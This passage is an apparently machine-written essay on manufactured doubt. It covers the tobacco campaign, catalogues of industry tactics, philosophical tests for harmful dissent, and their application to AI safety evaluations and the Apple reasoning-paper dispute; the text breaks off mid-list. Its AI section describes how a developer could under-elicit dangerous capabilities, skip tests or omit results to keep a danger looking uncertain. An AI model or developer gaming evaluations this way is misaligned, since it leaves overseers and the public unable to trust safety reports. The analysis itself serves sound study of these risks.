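# Warning signs of strategically manufactured doubt in AI safety science

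## What manufactured doubt is and how the tobacco industry made it

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty about a harm that someone with a stake in the outcome deliberately creates or inflates. Historians and public-health researchers developed the idea from the records of companies that sold cigarettes, lead, pesticides and fossil fuels, and that paid for research and publicity to make the dangers of their products look unsettled. AI safety science, which studies the harm artificial intelligence could do and how to prevent it, is a young field. Most of its large questions really are unsettled, and the companies that sell AI systems do much of the research, so manufactured doubt is both a reasonable worry and hard to recognise. Some critics make the opposite charge of manufactured alarm, in which an interested party deliberately inflates concern about a harm. Both charges need the same kind of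 evidence, and a suspicious pattern is not enough to prove either one.

### The cigarette campaign, 1953 to 1969

The cigarette companies left the fullest record of how to manufacture doubt. By the end of 1953, the popular press was spreading news of studies that tied smoking to lung cancer. On 14 December, the heads of almost every large American cigarette maker met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Liggett did not attend. The next day, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, they met John Hill, the head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to one of the firm's memos, the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In another, dated 24 December, the firm treated the cancer link as "a serious problem of public relations" and complained that nobody could "stop people from being interested in their health". Both memos appear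 in PBS's *A Council of War*, which dates the Plaza meeting to 15 December instead.

Hill had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. The historian Allan Brandt (2007), in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, describes how Hill and his staff weighed their options. They distrusted advertising because everyone knows that advertisers are self-interested. They also thought it shortsighted to attack the researchers personally or to issue blanket assurances of safety. Science had a reputation for disinterestedness that the companies lacked, so Hill decided that the industry had to take control of the science as well as the press coverage. His staff began looking for scientists who doubted the cancer link, criticised statistical methods, or had other theories of what causes cancer. Such scientists already existed, and presumably most of them meant what they said.

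The companies also agreed that none would seek an advantage by suggesting that its own brand was less risky than the others. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the appeal ruling in the US government's fraud case against the industry, quotes this promise. Competing openly on safety would have meant admitting that cigarettes carried risks.

On 4 January 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million people, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The text, preserved in the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *TIRC Announced*, is milder than its reputation. The companies acknowledged that "doctors of professional standing" had run the recent experiments on mice. They then said that, according to "distinguished authorities", lung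 cancer had many possible causes, the experts did not agree on which, and "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They said they believed their products to be harmless and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised a research committee under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute", with a board of advisers who had no interest in the cigarette trade.

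Part of this was fair comment at the time. Kessler, the trial judge in the fraud case, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus; the Surgeon General's 1964 report represented one. The Frank Statement was deceptive because of what the companies withheld. When they issued it, they had already documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to a trial court finding quoted in the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, summarised the Surgeon General's report in an internal memo before its release; Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes how the memo later leaked. After 1964 the companies could no longer fairly claim that experts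 disagreed, but they kept to their "open question" position, which they held for more than forty years in all.

The research committee differed from the one the advertisement had promised. Hill & Knowlton ran it, and its offices were one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of the sugar companies' internal documents, reports that the committee's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from the Sugar Research Foundation, which the sugar industry had formed in 1943 to fund research that supported its position. A 2025 history, *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods usually blamed on the tobacco industry. Hockett's move shows one way the methods could have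 reached the tobacco industry, but it is weaker evidence that they did.

The D.C. Circuit judges summarised evidence that the committee (by then the Council for Tobacco Research) and a sister body, the Tobacco Institute, put out misleading press releases, trained company spokesmen, tested some cigarettes, and funded "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and friendly witnesses for lawsuits. According to the Department of Justice brief, company lawyers directed research programmes of this kind, and the industry then cited the scientists' conclusions as disinterested work without mentioning who had paid for it. The industry also mailed physicians a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men", as public-health professor David Michaels told a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023).

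Michaels also quoted the campaign's most famous sentence, "Doubt is our product", which somebody at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 in a nine-page paper titled "Smoking and Health Proposal". The writer called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a way of "establishing a controversy". People who quote the paper seldom mention a list of objectives kept with it in the company's files, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces. One objective was to expose an "unprecedented and nefarious attack against the cigarette", and another was to unveil a plot against American free enterprise. Whoever wrote the list may well have believed it. People can sow doubt on purpose and still feel wronged, which is one reason outsiders find their intent so hard to judge.

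In the tobacco case, the courts did find intent to deceive, and they had unusually extensive evidence. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. The evidence included a senior Philip Morris executive's explanation that the aim was to "give smokers a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". Even so, the finding of fraud rested on inference. The judges compared what senior executives must have known from their companies' research with what they said in public, and concluded that they had lied. The companies did not contest the findings of fact on appeal. However, Kessler held that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market.

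### Two catalogues of tactics

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compares the tobacco industry's methods with those used elsewhere. It defines manufactured doubt as the "deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts" and of empirical evidence to serve an agenda, often for money. Goldberg and Vandenberg listed every deceptive practice they could find in tobacco documents, then revised the list as they studied four more cases, ending with 28 tactics. The additional cases were the coal industry, over black lung disease; the sugar industry, which deflected blame for heart disease onto fat; Syngenta, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine; and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down global warming, together with scientists associated with it.

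| How many of the five groups used it | Tactics in Goldberg and Vandenberg's list |
|---|---|
| All five | Attack study design; recruit reputable supporters; misrepresent data; use hyperbolic or absolutist language; influence government and laws |
| Four | Suppress incriminating information; publish misleading literature; blame other causes; define how to measure exposure or outcome; exploit scientific illiteracy; pose as a defender of health or truth |
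| Three | Host one-sided conferences; avoid or abuse peer review; hide involvement; develop a publicity strategy; appeal to the mass media; present the harm as normal |
| Two | Invoke liberty, censorship or overregulation; exploit victims' lack of money or influence; impede regulators; attack opponents; appeal to emotion; abuse credentials; abuse requests for data; claim a slippery slope |
| One | Alter the product to seem healthier; question causality inappropriately; argue against straw men |

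Goldberg and Vandenberg also distinguish people who manufacture doubt from those who only pass it on, such as a journalist or blogger who repeats a company's line in good faith. The distinction matters in AI, where arguments spread quickly. Repeating a bad argument about AI risk, in either direction, does not by itself show an intent to mislead.

Goldberg and Vandenberg's evidence doesn't show that the five tactics common to all five of their cases are the strongest indication that an industry is manufacturing doubt, as they argue. They chose cases that were already well documented and notorious for the damage done. A warning sign is a feature that appears more often in manufactured doubt than in honest dissent (disagreement that its author holds for reasons of evidence or argument, whoever benefits), so identifying one requires examining honest disputes too, and they examined none. Any of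 the five tactics may be just as common in honest disputes, and at least two plainly are. Scientists with no money at stake routinely criticize each other's study designs, and people with any cause look for respected supporters.

They concede much of this. They write that some of the tactics have legitimate uses, that no single tactic shows deception, and that suppressing a result should weigh more than hosting a meeting. Public health campaigners, they note, also exaggerate and hold conferences at which everyone agrees. They did not search the literature systematically, and where a document did not reveal intent, they inferred it from the wording of their sources. They also say that the absence of a tactic should not count as evidence against the charge. That is sensible when the records are thin, but it makes the list easier to use to build a case than to clear anyone.

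The other catalogue, *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), is broader. It draws on 68 pieces of literature about how corporations influence science, covering eight sectors: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco. It groups 64 specific practices into 19 strategies, and those into five broader ones. In the first broad strategy, companies shape which research is done and which results are published. For instance, when evidence linked smoking to cancer, the tobacco industry paid for studies of hormones and "nervous tension" as causes instead. In the second, companies influence how research is interpreted by attacking unwelcome studies and promoting stricter criteria for proof. In the third, they spread favourable findings through front groups, friendly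 experts and the press, and hide unfavourable ones. In the fourth, they change the rules by which governments use evidence. In the fifth, they build trust in their science by either displaying their links with universities or concealing their involvement.

Goldberg and Vandenberg list tactics used in arguments, while Legg and colleagues trace influence from the choice of research question through to regulation. The second approach is more useful for a field like AI safety, where much of the influence, if there is any, would come before anyone starts arguing. Legg and colleagues also recognize that a methodologically sound study can still serve its funder, because the funder chose a question whose answer would not threaten its interests. Checking such a study for errors would not reveal this influence.

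The strategies are strikingly but not perfectly consistent across the eight sectors, and the paper's text and table disagree about which strategy appears in only five. In the text, it is trust-building, and the first four strategies appear in all eight. In the table, trust-building appears in all eight, and the fourth strategy, which targets government rules, is missing for alcohol, extraction and gambling. The table's entries match its totals, so the table is probably right.

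The source of the evidence is a larger problem. Legg and colleagues found evidence of all 19 narrower strategies in the tobacco industry, 18 in chemicals and 10 in gambling. They warn against ranking the industries' conduct by these counts, because lawsuits have forced tobacco and chemical companies to release documents but have not yet forced gambling companies to, and covert practices leave little other evidence. They included only literature that investigates corporate influence, took 27 of the 68 items from the recommendations of experts on that subject, and recorded a strategy's purpose where the literature stated one. So their catalogue, like the other paper's list, can suggest where to look but cannot show how often innocent companies do the same things.

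### Where evidence about AI comes from

Neither catalogue covers AI, and the tactics do not carry over unchanged, because evidence about AI safety is produced differently. Before releasing a model, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs AI evaluations on it. These are structured tests of what the model can do, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or of what it tends to do, such as deceive its users. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. A tester who gives the model clumsy instructions, too few attempts or no tools can miss a dangerous ability. The company considers the results when deciding whether to release the model, and publishes a report, often called a system card, on the tests and their results. The company chooses the tests and, for the most part, what goes into the report.

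Outside researchers mostly need a developer's permission to study its models closely. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, include the non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute. When they examine a model before release, they agree with the company on how many days they get, which version they test, whether it has its safeguards, and what they may publish. Once a model is on sale, anyone can question it and write up the answers. But they can test only the finished product with its safeguards, and they can't see the training data or the company's records of how other people use it. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, which lets anyone with enough computing power study its inner workings, but the makers of the most capable models have mostly kept theirs private.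 The developers also employ many of the people who know how to do this work, and many outside researchers once worked for a developer, hope to, or need one's goodwill to get access.

Outside researchers could study the harms of smoking without the cigarette makers' permission, because they could find smokers and death certificates on their own. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published on the association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In the early 1950s, 22,000 American Cancer Society volunteers took the smoking histories of 187,766 healthy men in 394 counties and kept track of them. After 28 months, the researchers in charge, Hammond and Horn, reported that regular smokers had a death rate 63 per cent higher than men who had never smoked. Clarence Cook Little, the scientific director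 of the industry's committee, could do almost nothing about the study except comment on it. A magazine printed his comment alongside its cover story on the research, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?*.

Many of the harms that worry AI researchers have not happened and may never happen, so there are no death certificates to study. The closest equivalent to Hammond and Horn's data is a record of what models do across millions of conversations, which the developers hold. This changes what to look for. Tobacco companies had to dispute independent research in public, leaving a trail of evidence in advertisements, sponsored papers and the testimony of hired witnesses. An AI developer that wanted a danger to keep looking uncertain might not need to dispute anything. It could run a weak test, skip the test, or leave a result out of its report.

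Still, developers have decent reasons to limit access. Thieves want the weights, users expect privacy, and a full account of how a model helps with bioweapons would itself be a hazard. The tobacco analogy is also weak in two ways that people who use it tend to overlook. AI developers regularly publish unflattering findings about their own models, whereas the cigarette companies publicly denied what they acknowledged in private. AI developers also advertise safety against one another, which the cigarette companies agreed not to do. A sceptic will answer that a frightening report also advertises a powerful product. This is the charge of manufactured alarm, and it deserves the same scrutiny as the charge of manufactured doubt.

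Before anyone applies a tactic from the two lists to AI, they therefore need to establish how it works, what trace it leaves, who can see that trace, and what innocent cause could leave the same one.

The tobacco industry's special projects show why all four are necessary. Through them, the companies paid for results and witnesses that suited them in court. Any reader of the journals could see that the published work leaned one way, but a scientist who sincerely thought the case against smoking was weak could have written the same papers without being paid. The public learned about the payments long after the companies and their lawyers did, through leaks and lawsuits that helped fill the UCSF Industry Documents Library with 14 million tobacco company documents.

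The same exercise is harder for a developer's report that its model failed a test of some dangerous skill. The company may have held back on eliciting the skill because it wanted a low score, run out of time before the launch, or tried everything its testers could think of. The reported score would be the same in each case. Telling these cases apart would require the testers' logs, which the company holds.

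## How manufactured doubt differs from honest disagreement

Even with the testers' logs, an outsider would need a way to tell a convenient mistake from a deliberate one. Philosophers of science, thinking mostly of tobacco and climate change, have not agreed on where honest disagreement ends. Part of the difficulty is that an accusation of manufactured doubt usually conflates three questions: whether the claim is false, whether the person making it believes it, and whether somebody with a stake is paying to spread it.

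### Falsehood, sincerity and amplification

Whether a doubt is correct, whether the person voicing it is sincere, and whether it serves a paid campaign are separate questions. A scientist who said in January 1954 that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer could have been sincere and, by the standards of the day, correct, while still helping the cigarette companies' campaign, perhaps unknowingly. A tobacco executive who said in 1970 that the question was still open was wrong and, if the courts were right, knew it. A lone crank who rejects Einstein's theory of relativity is wrong but sincere, and nobody is paying to promote his claims.

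Whether a claim is false, whether the people making it are sincere, and whether it is being amplified are separate questions that need different evidence. To find out whether a claim is false, someone has to check the data or rerun the experiment. Evidence about sincerity, if there is any, comes from comparing what people say in private with what they say in public. Amplification leaves records such as invoices, press releases and conference programmes. Showing that a claim is false doesn't establish that anyone paid for it, or the reverse. Whether doubt is manufactured depends on its purpose, so the sponsor's sincerity can matter more than the scientist's.

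### Four conditions for harmful dissent

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to much regulation, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015) start from this offer in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*. They found it surprisingly hard to say what was wrong with it, even though it looks like an attempt to buy a conclusion.

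Wanting a particular result is normal. Scientists working within an established theory usually know how an experiment should turn out, and when it turns out differently, they first doubt their own technique. Wanting money or fame is also normal, and it can help by spreading researchers across rival approaches. A scientist who cared only about money would be dangerous, but outsiders can seldom show that a scientist has no other motive, and some climate sceptics may believe what they say. So Biddle and Leuschner wanted a test that doesn't depend on knowing scientists' motives.

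One account of how manufactured doubt differs from honest disagreement is based on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner gave the example that a claim that a drug has no serious side effects needs much stronger support than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. People who argue over "evidence-based" AI policy also disagree about how much evidence is enough. The two kinds of mistake often hurt different people. If regulators wrongly decide that a chemical is harmful, its makers lose money (a producer risk), but if they wrongly decide that it is safe, other people fall ill (a public risk).

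On Biddle and Leuschner's account, dissent from a hypothesis damages knowledge if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates an established standard of its field.
3. The research avoids producer risks at the expense of public risks.
4. Those risks fall largely on different parties.

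The condition about standards is the most important one, and Biddle and Leuschner illustrate it with bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that acts somewhat like the hormone oestrogen. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, while no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Following the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, Biddle and Leuschner call these studies biased because they broke toxicologists' explicit rule that test animals should respond to the kind of substance being tested. Favouring the producer isn't enough to make a study biased, since every experimenter has to trade false alarms against missed harms.

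Bad research doesn't always hold a field back. Physicists can ignore a flawed attack on relativity because nobody powerful gains from it. But climate scientists had to answer the same refuted objections repeatedly, and a congressman demanded computer code, lists of funding sources and much else from one of them. Biddle and Leuschner therefore claim only that dissent of this kind impedes knowledge in a society where well-funded networks are ready to spread it. They call the four conditions jointly sufficient but don't claim they are necessary, so dissent that fails to meet one of them may still do damage.

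### The case against policing dissent

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject efforts to identify and combat bad dissent, arguing that the usual criteria are flawed and that the usual remedies could make matters worse.

In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), the philosopher Boaz Miller objects to the four conditions. The conditions about producer risk miss some notorious cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, are arguing against the interests of drug companies. The climate dispute has producers on both sides, since companies that sell alternative energy gain when people accept that fossil fuels are warming the planet. As Miller says, this doesn't refute a list of sufficient conditions, but a test that misses such clear cases isn't very useful.

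The condition about standards faces a deeper objection, because the parties often disagree about whether anyone violated them. When two critics attacked the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures, they discarded as noise a pattern that the graph's defenders regard as the signal. Biddle and Leuschner side with the defenders and cite later analyses that support the defenders' view. But a reader who can't follow the statistics has to decide whom to believe before applying the condition, which was supposed to help with that decision.

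Simpler tests do worse. For example, a rule against financial interests would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety with investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair with investments in alternative energy. Furman's review, also titled *The Fight against Doubt*, repeats both examples and reports that tests for bad faith and for scientific credentials fail in the same way, by flagging useful critics or missing harmful ones.

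In *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, De Melo-Martín and Intemann propose instead to put most of the effort into relations between scientists and the public. They give the example of Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of at least implicit racism and turned to dissidents for advice. This led to about 330,000 avoidable deaths. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the dissidents would hardly have mattered without the mistrust. In an earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), they called targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous".

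Miller is one of two philosophers who have tried to repair the conditions. He would call dissent inappropriate if the process that produced it was politically illegitimate, if it would distribute the risks of error unjustly, or if its thresholds for evidence fall outside a workable range. The evidence condition is the easiest to apply. A field could sensibly set its cut-off for statistical significance at 6 per cent instead of 5, but at 45 per cent it would be accepting results little better than chance. Similarly, a researcher who has seen nearly all the ladybirds die by day eight of one trial may not stop recording the next trial on day seven. The fairness condition is harder to accept. Miller argues that bad value judgements undermine the knowledge claims built on them, but a claim can put its risks on the wrong people and still be true.

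Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, keeps the original four conditions but scores each by degree and weighs them together. This covers the cases that the original version missed, but it also makes it easier for a hostile judge to reach the verdict they want.

Biddle and Leuschner's argument depends on a field having standards settled enough for violations to be visible, and on interested parties in society exploiting the results. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's argument depends on the premises that mistakenly silencing a good critic is worse than tolerating a bad one, and that bad dissent does little harm while people trust science. Mbeki's case supports the second premise, but the tobacco case is evidence against it, because the cigarette companies' campaign exploited the public's trust in scientists. De Melo-Martín and Intemann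 would presumably answer that this trust was unwarranted. But then people need a way to tell which scientists deserve trust, which is most of the original problem. Their warning about silencing critics is stronger, but it still allows responses that silence no one, such as a journalist reporting who paid for a study.

### How much a warning sign is worth

None of these philosophers offers a test that sorts every case, so an investigator can only estimate how likely it is that doubt was manufactured. That estimate depends on how common the observed signs are in manufactured doubt compared with honest dissent, and on how likely manufacture was before the investigator saw those signs.

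These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 disputes involve manufactured doubt, a starting probability of 10 per cent. Suppose also that an industry-funded author appears in 60 per cent of manufactured disputes and 30 per cent of honest ones. What appears to be an internal plan to create doubt comes to light in 40 per cent of manufactured disputes and 2 per cent of honest ones, where an ambiguous memo may be mistaken for such a plan.

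| What the investigator finds | Manufactured disputes | Honest disputes | Probability of manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Industry funding (twice as common) | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| An internal plan (twenty times as common) | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| Full records that show no industry funding | 40 | 630 | 6% |

Even the internal plan leaves almost a one-in-three chance that the doubt was honest. If only 1 per cent of disputes involved manufacture, the same plan would raise the probability of manufacture to about 17 per cent. People who disagree about how often companies manufacture doubt can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same plan. The last row also qualifies Goldberg and Vandenberg's advice not to count a missing tactic as evidence of innocence. Its absence should count a little, provided someone looked for the tactic and was in a position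 to see it.

Warning signs are seldom independent, so counting them can overstate the evidence that doubt was manufactured. If three signs were independent and each was twice as common in manufactured doubt as in honest disagreement, together they would be eight times as common, and would raise a 10 per cent probability of manufactured doubt to 47 per cent. But imagine a company that pays for a study, has its press office announce the results and invites the author to speak at its conference. An investigator could count three signs. If the company does the same for every study it funds, honest or not, the announcement and the invitation follow from the payment and add no evidence. The probability is then 18 per cent, the same as for the payment alone.

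To multiply these ratios correctly, the investigator would have to look only at disputes that involve the payment and estimate how much more common the press release is in the manufactured ones than in the honest ones, then do the same for the invitation. Three accusations from one hostile witness raise a similar problem, because if the witness misread the documents, all three may be wrong. This is the main reason to be wary of long lists of tactics, since a list with 28 entries can make a single funding relationship look like many independent pieces of evidence.

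### Scepticism about superintelligence in 2018

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked in "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool" (2018) whether the tobacco industry's strategy of manufacturing doubt had spread to AI. Sceptics of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, doubted that anyone would build it or that it would be dangerous. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which is meant to improve understanding of the subject, from politicised scepticism, which serves another purpose.

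Most of what Baum found looked honest. Sceptics were not buying advertisements, and much of the argument took place in peer-reviewed journals. One sceptic, Oren Etzioni, quoted a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, then apologised. Baum did see hints of politics. Some academics wanted to protect a field that had lost funding when earlier grand predictions failed, and some technology executives had an obvious reason to dislike regulation. An earlier survey of 45 projects to build AI with general abilities found that only two dismissed concern about the risks.

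Baum thought that politicised scepticism, if it came, could work unusually well. Many of the people best placed to judge the danger would be building the technology, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had also studied its effect on cancer. Many sceptics had no industry ties, which made them more persuasive, and a company could use their sincere arguments for its own ends. Baum also foresaw the reverse, in which companies voice concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. This is similar to the charge that AI alarm is manufactured.

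The four conditions are hard to apply to this case. Wrongly dismissing a real danger could be catastrophic, so the condition about severe consequences holds, and any losses to the companies would fall on different people from the harm to everyone else. But in 2018 there was no scientific consensus for the sceptics to dissent from, and no established standard for predicting the behaviour of a machine that nobody had built, so a sceptic could hardly violate one. For the same reasons, the conditions would also miss someone who manufactured doubt on purpose.

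Baum's own test is purpose, which Biddle and Leuschner had set aside as too hard to establish, and it is hard to apply to Baum's example of the psychologist Steven Pinker. Baum admits that Pinker's motives were undocumented, but suggests that he may have politicised the subject because his arguments were poorly informed and seemed to serve a broader story about human progress. This is evidence that Pinker was wrong, but very weak evidence of his purpose.

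### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple reported a failure in "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

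Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, around eight or nine disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Apple's paper wasn't about safety, but anyone who wanted to play down the danger of AI could use it. Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* noted that it came out days before Apple's own AI announcements, and a suspicious reader could point to that timing. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, used it against them in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, though he conceded that many people also fail at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. The programmer Simon Willison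 was calmer in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* and treated it as a thorough version of trick questions already known to trip models up.

The best-known rebuttal, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days and showed that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without anyone being left with the wrong companions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is no more than 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the boat's capacity. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested six or more and marked the models wrong for failing.

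Lawsen also argued that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write. Several models did very well when asked for a short program that would solve the 15-disk version, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The rebuttal contained an arithmetic error and a mistaken assumption about how the models set out their answers, both of which Lawsen corrected. Lawsen also admitted that accuracy collapsed well before the models reached their output limit, and fell back on the claim that they had chosen to stop early. Claude Opus wrote most of this defence, and its maker, Anthropic, was one of the companies whose models were under test.

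Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and adding an appendix that answered their critics. They kept the main claim. In the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, long before length could be the problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* re-ran both puzzles and likewise found that models had trouble at around eight disks for reasons beyond the length of the answer.

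*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the drop than a collapse of reasoning. In this model, small errors in how a system attends to earlier text build up over a long repetitive task until one is large enough to produce a wrong answer. The formula for accuracy uses the length of the task and only two adjustable numbers, roughly a rate of noise and a count of the plausible wrong answers. It predicts nearly perfect scores on short tasks and a steep fall on long ones. Raju and Netrapalli tested it with about 200,000 prompts on three models and eight kinds of task. The formula fitted most of the tasks well, but it did not fit one of them until they altered that task. The obvious alternative, a fixed and independent chance of a slip at every step, did not fit. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models,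 and the paper discloses this.

Part of the original paper was plainly wrong. The drop in accuracy was real, but later models have done far harder mathematics and programming than these puzzles require, which makes a fundamental barrier look even less likely. The revision is better evidence of sincerity than any of these findings, because people who want a controversy to continue have little reason to withdraw their own data and print their critics' objections. The timing is only weak evidence of manufactured doubt, since large technology companies make announcements so often, and no evidence has emerged that Apple paid anyone to spread the result.

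By the four conditions, the first version broke a basic standard when it scored impossible puzzles as failures, and the revision mostly fixed this. The condition about producer risks is harder to apply here than with bisphenol A, where everyone knew which result the manufacturers wanted. A finding that AI models can't reason embarrasses the companies that sell them, but it also gives those companies an argument against regulation.

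## Selective funding of favourable research

Researchers employed by Apple wrote *The Illusion of Thinking*. Their employment shows who paid for the work, but not whether the money affected it. Companies can get favourable research in at least three ways, two of which can work even if every scientist involved is honest.

The crudest way for a company to get favourable research is to commission a conclusion, as the cigarette companies did through the special projects their lawyers directed. Selective funding is subtler, because the company finds researchers whose methods or views already favour it, pays them, and leaves them to work freely. Philosophers call this industrial selection. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) names and analyses another practice, in which a company pays for accurate research on other causes of the harm its product does.

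Their main example is Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and weight, partly through a group called the Global Energy Balance Network. Critics complained that people who hear a great deal about exercise will blame soft drinks less. They didn't accuse the scientists of fraud or error, and lack of exercise does contribute to obesity.

Research on exercise can weaken even a perfectly rational person's belief that sugary drinks cause obesity, although none of it is about sugary drinks. O'Connor and Freeborn illustrate the reasoning with a cold. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they have a cold should raise that to about 65 per cent after a bout of sneezing. If they then learn that the pollen count is high, they should lower it again, because pollen may account for the sneezing.

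The tobacco industry tried this with passive smoking. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science*, the industry's Center for Indoor Air Research paid in the 1980s for work on problems such as dirty air filters. Rival industries sometimes do it to each other. The sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease while the British Egg Marketing Board and the National Dairy Council funded research on sugar and heart disease. Evidence of such a strategy would be in the funder's full list of grants, which usually only the funder has, and in which findings its press office promotes.

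### The heart-rhythm drugs

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains selective funding through the history of anti-arrhythmic drugs, which doctors prescribed to steady an irregular heartbeat. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so many cardiologists expected the drugs to prevent them. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make the heartbeat worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. Lown's group judged the drugs by counting deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle checked whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks.

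Drug companies sought out researchers who used the quick method. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should assess the drugs. One speaker there called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure deaths. Researchers who disagreed attended but were not on the programme. Industry-funded researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the agency's advisory panels. During the 1980s, researchers without industry funding adopted the quick method too. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

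Morganroth had recommended the same methods before receiving industry money, and many industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers. Winkle also took industry money, but the companies cancelled the contracts after Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously. These cancellations are the most telling evidence in the case, because a company can have many innocent reasons to fund someone with a cheap, fast method, but fewer to stop when that person finds a danger.

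Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that selection alone could mislead a field. In it, 20 researchers compare giving no drug, which succeeds half the time, with giving the drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. It works like this:

1. Each researcher has a method that shifts the success rates they observe. The computer draws these rates at random around the true ones, so some methods flatter the drug, and a few make it look better than no treatment.
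2. In each round, researchers run trials of whichever option they currently think is better. Each runs between 50 and 100 trials. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.
3. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points. It asks for nothing in return.
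4. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The chance of copying a given researcher is that researcher's share of all the trials, so someone who runs twice as many is twice as likely to pass on their method.

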